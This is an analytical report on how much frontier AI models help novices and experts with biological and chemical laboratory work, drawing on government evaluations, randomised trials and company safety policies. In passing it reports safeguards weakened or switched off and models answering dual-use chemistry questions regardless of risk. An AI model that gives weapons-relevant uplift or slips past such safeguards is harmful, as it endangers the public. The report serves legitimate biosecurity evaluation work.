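The British government's testers have published good evidence that AI models help people without scientific training write workable laboratory plans, but much less on whether those people could carry out the plans. The American centre's most detailed public results on biology date from late 2024, when the models it tested still did worse than human experts on most tasks.

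### Models against people with PhDs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results in May 2024. They are listed in *Updates on AISI's work* and give a snapshot of its tests in chemistry, biology and other fields. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is much fuller and covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems.

The institute tests scientific knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. They cover experimental design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. Experts scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. In 2022 models scored about 40% less than the biologists. A model first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 61%, a relative lead of 60%. Models' lead in chemistry was smaller.

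Some of the questions ask what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which is where OpenAI expects novices to struggle most. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions of this kind. A model first outperformed experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024. By the end of 2025 every frontier model UK AISI tested could do so, and the best scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts. This figure comes from written answers to set questions, not from models advising people at the bench, although UK AISI's summary describes it as a lead in "troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments".

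In another test, the institute gave models a photograph with each question, as a beginner might. Experts averaged between 42% and 64% on the three tasks, and models first beat them in mid-2025. Sending pictures could especially help novices, who may not know how to describe what has gone wrong.

Not all the experts were laboratory scientists. UK AISI counted some professional experience, including four or more years in biosecurity policy, as equivalent to a doctorate, and people with that background may have done little recent laboratory work. Language models graded the answers, and the institute is still working on how to check their grading. But the institute thinks it may have underestimated the models, because it often couldn't train them further and gave them less computing power than they could have used.

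### Novices on paper and at the bench

UK AISI has also compared people with and without AI, which measures uplift in a way that testing a model against experts does not. It asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. People who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

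Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. UK AISI didn't publish the success rates, but if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times as many. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely" and that the institute had tested this in a real laboratory. The institute compared the two groups on paper, and scientists tried out some protocols written by models in a laboratory to check the grading.

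Even so, UK AISI's result is stronger evidence of uplift to novices than the companies' early planning trials, and it comes from testers who don't sell a model. If UK AISI used the usual 95% interval, a simple comparison of two groups would have needed at least about 260 protocols to produce an interval this narrow, although some people may have written several. On the same assumption, the result would also easily meet the stricter 0.005 significance level. It supports the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI to treat their models as able to help novices.

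Published laboratory evidence is much thinner. UK AISI reports that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't say how many novices took part, what they attempted, or how many people succeeded without a model. If most people in a comparison group also succeeded, the model added little. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully, and people who fail early have less reason to keep asking.

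UK AISI withheld the content of its high-risk tests and some of its methods to prevent misuse. It also combined results from different companies' models without naming the models, to show trends rather than rank developers. Those are reasonable grounds for leaving out a task or a model's name, but they don't explain why the institute left out the number of novices or their success rate, which would be of no use to an attacker. Ho and Berg made the same complaint about the companies.

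UK AISI says it hopes to publish more of its laboratory results. It has already allowed results on hacking to be published. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial with 157 participants that the institute commissioned and RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

The best public source on how many people succeeded in a government laboratory is the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, published in December 2025. All four researchers work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of them in its National Security AI Office. The pilot was the laboratory's own research, not an official evaluation by the American testing centre. It was done with access to ChatGPT and some technical help from OpenAI.

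The ten volunteers had about three days to complete the procedure with bacteria, and anyone who failed could try again. Those with ChatGPT used OpenAI's o1 model.

| Outcome | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed success | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The researchers' text mentions only one second-attempt success in the internet group, but their total and their record of each participant both imply two.

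On the final measure, the groups differed by one person. The gap at the first attempt was larger, but if AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more could have reached the customary 5% significance level. The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but also with no uplift.

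The design made uplift harder to detect in other ways. When volunteers got stuck, a specialist offered help without leading them directly to the next step. This let the researchers watch people attempt every stage, but it also gave the internet group some of the expert advice that the AI was supposed to replace. Three of the five people in the internet group finished, so even if everyone in the AI group had finished, their completion rate would have been only 1.67 times as high.

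The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. Volunteers complained that o1's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work, whereas a benchmark might reward those long answers for completeness. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running one or more large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to identify where AI helps, and then turning those points into tests that evaluators can run on any new model. Evaluators would then not need a laboratory trial for every release. But the tests would need updating, because the researchers also found that changes in how people interact with a model can affect how much it helps them.

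### British work on biology in 2026

UK AISI's list of publications to November 2026 includes only two posts from that year labelled chemistry and biology, both dated October 26. Neither measures how much a chatbot helps a person.

UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test the institute built with SecureBio. Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of a tool's design, to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse. The institute points out that this protection could fail if an AI agent can work out the rest.

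In the test, an agent must build and train a version of a published tool from limited information, without internet access. *ReproBAIT* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that agents did well on some of the tools' functions but none clearly reproduced the most complex tools. OpenAI's models had high average scores on SecureBio's similar task, but they could still have failed on the hardest tools, which may be the ones that developers most want to control access to.

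The researchers also found moderate evidence that agents remembered some of the tools from their training, but couldn't tell how much this had helped. An agent that remembers a published tool may do much worse with one whose details have never been public. The result is more relevant to expert users and novel weapons than to beginners, and it covers only one part of what an expert would need.

Government testers also examine safeguards. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, although some took far more effort to find than others. Its other October post, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), describes a safeguard for biology models that worked but might not last.

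### What the American centre has published

According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's plan puts the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in biology. But CAISI has published more about hacking than about biology.

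The US centre's most detailed biological results come from two joint tests with Britain, done when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared in November 2024, four weeks after the model's release. The *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed in December, 13 days after o1 came out. Both companies had received the findings before they released the models.

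US AISI and UK AISI ran separate tests, and only US AISI published its biological results. UK AISI said in both cases that it was not publishing its own "at this time", though it did publish its hacking results. The technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) has six pages on biology and fourteen on hacking.

US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. For the first two kinds of question in the table, it gave the models specialised software, because the human experts had also been able to use tools. The o1 results come from a second technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

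| What the questions cover | Number | Upgraded Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Worse |
| Planning multi-step DNA work | 33 | Much worse | Worse |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Much worse | Worse |
| Figures from papers | 181 | Much worse | Worse |
| Tables from papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

These results depend a good deal on how the testers ran the tests. Software tools greatly improved both models' scores on the sequence questions. When US AISI used o1's most common answer over 20 tries, the model reached about expert level on planning DNA work. When the testers removed the multiple-choice options from some sequence questions, o1 and most of the other models did worse. The planning results are also imprecise, because with only 33 questions a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage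 points.

In mid-2024, UK AISI found for the first time that a model, which it didn't name, beat its experts at troubleshooting. US AISI, however, found that both of these later models did worse than experts on questions about laboratory protocols, which include troubleshooting. Both findings could be right, because the British questions were open-ended and private, and the two institutes compared the models with different groups of people.

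For the o1 test, specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped US AISI with the biology. But the questions came from a public benchmark, so the published results don't show whether the government's secret knowledge improved the test. In the Sonnet report, US AISI acknowledged that it had examined practical research skills and not knowledge of biological weapons. It added that once models matched experts on such questions, laboratory uplift studies could better indicate the models' real-world effect.

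Since then the centre has hired a contractor, Signature Science, to help test models' chemical and biological abilities before release, under an agreement worth up to $3 million, according to the company. The centre's draft guidance on uplift, published by NIST, covers how to run such evaluations and doesn't report findings about any model.

### DualChem

The centre and Scale AI produced their first joint benchmark, DualChem, on October 28, 2026, about 20 months after announcing their partnership. It covers chemistry, which FedScoop reports the government chose when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

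Experts selected DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with PhDs checked them. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, but Scale wanted realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, since a method for making a useful substance may also work for a dangerous one. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Their judgements of how serious the risk was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

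Answering an ambiguous question may be reasonable, because most people who ask one are probably students or working chemists. The lack of a link between risk and refusal is more worrying, because it suggests that the models weren't weighing harm against benefit as Scale's researchers expected. Sehwag said the aim was to study how much uplift a novice could get. But a model could score 67% on questions a novice would never think to ask, and the benchmark scores only models' answers, without comparing people with and without AI.

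Scale published these results, and the centre has not said publicly what it thinks they mean. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, said it was for the government to analyse them and make the policy decisions.

### When a government and a company test the same model

OpenAI's o1 offers the clearest chance to compare a government's results with a developer's. The *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the British and American tests but doesn't include their results. For its own assessment, OpenAI brought in biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, the firm the American centre later hired. They used a version of o1 without safeguards in 34 scenarios to test whether it could help design novel weapons. They rated the risk medium in 22 scenarios, low in 12, and high or critical in none. The model could summarise published research well, but the experts found no significant uplift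 in designing new threats that would work.

US AISI's result is consistent with OpenAI's. It found o1 broadly comparable to other leading models and behind human experts on most tasks. But the agreement is weak evidence, because OpenAI's experts judged help with novel weapons, while the government scored ordinary research skills. The versions tested may also have differed. The version the governments tested had trouble using software tools, and they warned that a better-adjusted one might do better. Neither test measured help to novices. The Los Alamos pilot tried to, with the same model, but was too small to be conclusive.

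Future agreement between the centre and OpenAI may also be weaker evidence if both rely on Signature Science, because the same firm's biologists could overlook the same danger twice.

Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that within a year Claude went from doing worse than leading virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test to comfortably beating them. UK AISI also saw models overtake experts on its own troubleshooting questions. For Anthropic's models, the public record allows only this comparison of trends, because the two tests used different questions and experts, and UK AISI's figures can't be matched to any version of Claude.

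Britain has also tested individual Claude models. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the original version of that model, quotes a statement that UK AISI tested it before release and shared the results with the American institute. The post's author suspected that the British testers had only limited access, which would make a reassuring result less informative. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a separate section for UK AISI, but it is part of the tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

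Comparing government results with companies' own would matter most for the models that companies now treat as able to help novices make known weapons. UK AISI published reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026, but both were about hacking. The public therefore has no British or American government result to compare with Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, or with OpenAI's judgement that Astra falls short of Critical.

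The testers may well have reached a view. UK AISI writes in the *Trends Report* that it assesses models against the companies' own thresholds, and it passes its chemical and biological findings directly to leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers also share many details of their evaluations with national institutes. If UK AISI had disagreed with a company about a threshold, it could have told the company and the government without the public knowing.

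## What trials by research groups have found

Research groups outside companies and governments have published the most detailed uplift trials. They report how many people took part and how many succeeded, which UK AISI did not do for its laboratory results. The two most important trials were published in February 2026 and tested AI models from mid-2025. Novices with AI did several times better than those without it on computer-based tasks, but very few people in either group finished the laboratory work, and AI made no clear difference there.

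### RAND's planning trial

The oldest of these trials is now mainly of historical interest. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a planning trial that RAND ran with chatbots available in summer 2023. RAND funded the trial with gifts from supporters and operating income. The 45 participants were researchers from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They worked in teams of three, most of which included someone with experience in biology.

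Twelve teams took part in the main comparison. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight specialists in biology and security graded the plans on a scale from 1 to 9.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

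The models' safeguards were on, and one model refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The result therefore applies to the public versions of those models and does not show what they could have done without refusals. The differences between teams' scores were also larger than any likely effect of AI. Of three extra teams, one experienced with chatbots wrote the highest-scoring plan, while two with little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last. Mouton and colleagues attributed the top score to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. The graders also did not discuss that plan as a group, a step that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

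RAND announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the announcement might overstate the result, since the trial had tested only planning. A year later, other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. They based this on examples of the models' guidance and had no comparison group.

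### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The companies' Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over how Active Site designed or ran the trial.

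The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the main kinds of laboratory work involved. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they match the attackers described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold better than philosophy graduates would. After everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety filters off.

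The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks on five low-risk tasks. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it. Unlike Romero-Severson and colleagues, Active Site gave no technical help to anyone who got stuck, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

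People often quote a figure from this trial that is more favourable to AI, a ratio of 1.42. It comes from an unplanned analysis in which Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to estimate how much AI would help with a typical task of this kind. If the assumptions of their statistical model are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.4 according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* These estimates make better use of the data than the main measure, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

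AI helped most clearly on one of the core tasks, which 69% of people with AI completed, compared with 55% of those without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as 19%.

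People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded. Anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, so these results are weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be.

Participants were not very impressed by the models. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Four in ten people with AI never sent a model a picture. UK AISI has reported that novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success on the one task where they could check, although their data can't rule out a fairly strong one.

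Most specialists had expected AI to help more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of people with AI to complete the core tasks and 12% of people without it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, at 40% and 30%.

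The forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI in eight weeks. They expected 27%, but only four of 77 succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%. They may still have been right about how much AI multiplies a small chance of success. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for that ratio.

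### 57 novices at the computer

Scale AI ran the computer study with SecureBio and researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang and colleagues don't name an outside funder. Of the 57 novices, ten had no scientific background and spent two months answering written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

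Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for novices with it, or about three and a half times as many correct answers. They reported the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, like UK AISI's figure for written protocols. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI. Expert virologists had averaged about 22% without AI.

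Such a large effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not apply to all novices. Comparing each person's written work with and without AI removes the effect of differences in ability, but the written results come from only ten people, too few to show how much uplift varies among novices. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, which most beginners lack. Most people doing the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with very hard questions when they had no AI, which could have made the uplift look larger.

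Models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. On one benchmark, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Some users were apparently rejecting correct answers or asking questions that led to worse ones.

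The main exception was a public benchmark of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, so the novices may have added less than the scores suggest.

Benchmark scores can therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice today. But they may also indicate how much it could help the same novice with more practice, or if the novice copied its answer, so there is little reassurance in finding that a model outperforms its users on computer work.

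AI made no clear difference on one long computing task, where people with it scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, part of AI's benefit elsewhere came from helping people find the right source. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence.

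Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards hardly hindered participants. Their summary states that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information, but in their detailed results they write only that this share gave no indication of difficulty. Participants who didn't mention a refusal may not have met one, or may not have thought it worth recording. The finding is a reason to test safeguards directly, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

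### Why both results can be right

Both trials used much the same models, so the difference between their results can't be due to the models. Part of it comes from how the researchers reported their results. The table gives all the results as success rates. For the computer study, it converts the odds ratio and its interval by assuming that 5% of answers were correct without AI.

| What the trial measured | With AI | Without AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
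|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks, adjusted accuracy (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% | 5% | About 3.5 | About 2.4 to 5.3 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task, pooled estimate (Hong and colleagues) | Not given | Not given | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

On this scale, the low end of the computer study's interval is just below the high end of the laboratory trial's. An effect of about two and a half times would barely fit both, so it is more likely that AI really helped less in the laboratory.

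In computer-based tasks, a model can often do all the work, and the user only has to pass on the answer. In a laboratory, the user has to turn the answer into physical work, notice when it goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. Many biology benchmarks don't capture this difficulty, because experts write the questions.

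The laboratory trial also required people to succeed at several tasks. If AI raised a novice's chance of completing each of three independent tasks by a quarter, the chance of completing all three would almost double, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is 1.95. But when only one person in 15 completes all three without AI, a trial with about 75 people in each group would probably not detect even that increase. A real effect can therefore show up as small gains on single tasks and no visible gain overall. A single very hard task can also hide the effect, and two of the three core tasks had failure rates above 80% in both groups.

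The computer study is strong evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices more help than an internet search alone, but it doesn't show that any of the novices could have used the answers. The laboratory trial makes it very unlikely that those models could have taken most novices through the work in eight weeks. Its pooled estimate suggests that AI didn't triple their success on a typical task, but is consistent with a doubling, no effect or a small decrease.

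### Bad advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The review weakened the obvious first explanation for the laboratory result, which was that biology takes hands-on skill that a chatbot can't supply.

One of the core tasks began with choices that participants could make entirely at the computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI appeared to have got the first of these right, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. According to the notebooks, however, many people had asked for the correct materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and the 12 who succeeded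 make up 41% of that group.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that 41% is an upper estimate, because nobody knows how the others would have done with a correct plan. The 29 who had one may also have been more able. Still, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked, partly because of the models' advice, so much of the gap between computer and laboratory results in this task arose during the work at the computer.

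This makes the trial a poorer guide to current models than if manual skill had been the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. However, their evidence concerns the quality of advice, and some people given a correct plan will still fail to carry it out.

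In October 2026, shortly before the reanalysis appeared, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) went further, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, not on a trial. Active Site's results partly support their argument. More than half of the people with only the internet completed a core task that the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a teacher. But only about 6% of participants completed all three core tasks, even with equipment, materials and eight weeks. Inexperience was still a considerable obstacle for most people in 2025, though perhaps not a reliable one.

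No research group appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, explained for METR (2026) why such trials fall behind new models. This one took four people more than a year to set up, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, but Righetti considers skilled staff harder to find than money. He estimates that LAB-Bench, the public benchmark that the American government's testers used, cost about $2.9 million to develop.

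Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks that companies run on every model are still a good guide. Between trials, a company would release its models, then tighten their safeguards if a later trial produced worrying results. Righetti recognises that this works only if the company can still change the safeguards. It can't do so once people have downloaded a model's weights.

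### The sceptics' objection

In December 2024, before any of these larger trials, Peppin and colleagues, including researchers from the AI developer Cohere, reviewed the evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They concluded that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage, often speculative, and weak in their methods and transparency. On this view, the research was too immature to be a basis for policy. They also found that the available evidence did not suggest that the models of the time posed an immediate risk. They argued that anyone claiming otherwise needed a sound account of how AI would increase the danger and a rigorous test of that account.

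The trials available in 2024 were small. RAND's main comparison had 12 teams, and OpenAI's trial had too few participants to detect moderate uplift. The 2026 trials are much better. Active Site registered its main measure before participants started work, did not tell the judges which participants had used AI, and published its analysis code. It also reported a result that most specialists had not expected, which should reassure anyone who suspects that biosecurity researchers only find what they are looking for.

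The computer study weakens the common argument that chatbots aren't a worry because dangerous information is online anyway. Mouton and colleagues had observed that the troubling answers in their trial mostly repeated what was on the internet. But Zhang's novices all had the internet too, and without AI they answered about one question in 20 correctly, so information can be public without a beginner being able to find, understand and apply it.

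The trials do not fully answer the objection about how AI would increase the danger. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and its participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. An attacker would have to obtain everything without being noticed. None of the trials measured whether people could do that, or how many would try.

Forecasts are the closest anyone has come to linking the laboratory trial to actual risk. Parry and colleagues asked for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a future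 trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, so the forecasters evidently think the trial measures something relevant. But they disagreed widely about the risk. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

Sceptics and their critics also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Righetti argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop and get better with use. By the time a conclusive trial was finished, companies would already have replaced the models it tested. The sceptics' best reply is that filters also block legitimate biologists. The trials so far support safeguards that companies can adjust as evidence comes in, but they don't support the claim that AI has already enabled beginners to make biological weapons.

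### Trained biologists

The laboratory trial studied only novices, while the companies' higher thresholds, CB-2 and Critical, mostly concern help to experts. Companies have tested experts in written exercises, but no public laboratory trial appears to have compared trained biologists working with and without AI.

The results for novices are a poor guide to what a trial of specialists would find. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, suggests that specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than basic skills. People from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist might also have noticed some of the bad advice that misled Active Site's participants, so the same models could have helped experts more than novices, even though experts had less to learn.

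Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Teams of specialists are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that others could misuse needs closer supervision. Many experts would also complete a routine task without AI, so researchers would have to measure something other than success, such as the time saved. If completion times typically varied by half the average, a trial would need about 63 experts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 25% saving. The larger of Anthropic's recent planning exercises had 16 participants in each scenario.

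Active Site thinks researchers could extend its method to people with more training, such as PhD students. Until someone does this, judgements about whether a model gives experts dangerous help in the laboratory will rest on benchmarks, paper exercises and the opinions of experts who try the model.

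## Who pays, appoints and directs the evaluators

No trial has settled how much current models help with making biological weapons, so anyone assessing a model's danger has to rely partly on judgement, which their interests can influence. Supporters of government testing say that companies have money at stake and governments don't. Companies' financial interest is easy to document, although critics say it can lead them to stress danger as well as play it down. Governments have interests too, and during 2026 the White House took closer control of the American testers.

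### What a dangerous result costs a company

A developer that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a release or turn away paying customers while its rivals carry on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), speaking only for himself. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4, roughly the threshold it now calls CB-2. Karnofsky thought this could badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that protections would be strong enough in time. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

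Karnofsky was defending a change to the policy, and his account of the pressure helped his argument. It is still an awkward thing for an employee to admit, and such pressure could influence Anthropic's findings because no score decides whether a model has reached CB-2. Staff who hoped that a model had not reached it could give more weight to the weaknesses that experts noticed than to the model's high scores, without falsifying anything.

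The sums involved have since grown. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in a sale that raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Before the sale, Anthropic had to file an S-1, which describes its business and risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Investors who bought shares on that basis won't welcome a test result that holds back a major model. AI companies also commonly pay staff partly in shares, so employees who run the tests may themselves lose money from such a result.

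Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake would help choose the company's directors. But Mowshowitz found that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Companies also have reasons to take danger seriously, including lawsuits and embarrassment. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons much harder to trick than they would otherwise have been. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and he thinks a public goal got them to cooperate. But when he wrote this, those filters had been off on Anthropic's contractor platforms for nine months. The goal had made staff work hard on the protections they were considering, but they had overlooked those platforms.

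### The pledge to pause

When Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, it cited ambiguous thresholds as well as less careful rivals. It wrote that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, and gave biology as an example. Its quick tests could no longer support a claim that the risk was low, but they couldn't establish that it was high either, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported didn't settle the question. With that evidence, the company had little hope of persuading other developers or governments to act with it.

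Anthropic added that the US government now cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety, and that some of the protections in the old policy might be impossible for a single company to build. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to take on such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

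GovAI points out that a footnote in the pledge had always let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Many people took the pledge as binding anyway, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they doubt that a published report admitting to such risks would alarm people as much as a pause would.

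Anthropic can now declare that a model has reached CB-2 without having to stop work, so it has less to lose from an honest declaration. Karnofsky expected this to make its risk reports more candid. Anthropic raised the threshold in May and has not declared that any model has reached it. If fear of a pause had been holding back a declaration, we might have expected one soon after February. The models may fall short of the threshold, as the outside critics of Anthropic's September card thought likely, or other pressures, such as the coming share sale, may now be discouraging a declaration. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the internal discussions.

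Karnofsky doesn't believe a policy like this one would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. He wrote that if regulators concluded from the change that "We can't leave this up to the companies", they would be right.

### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

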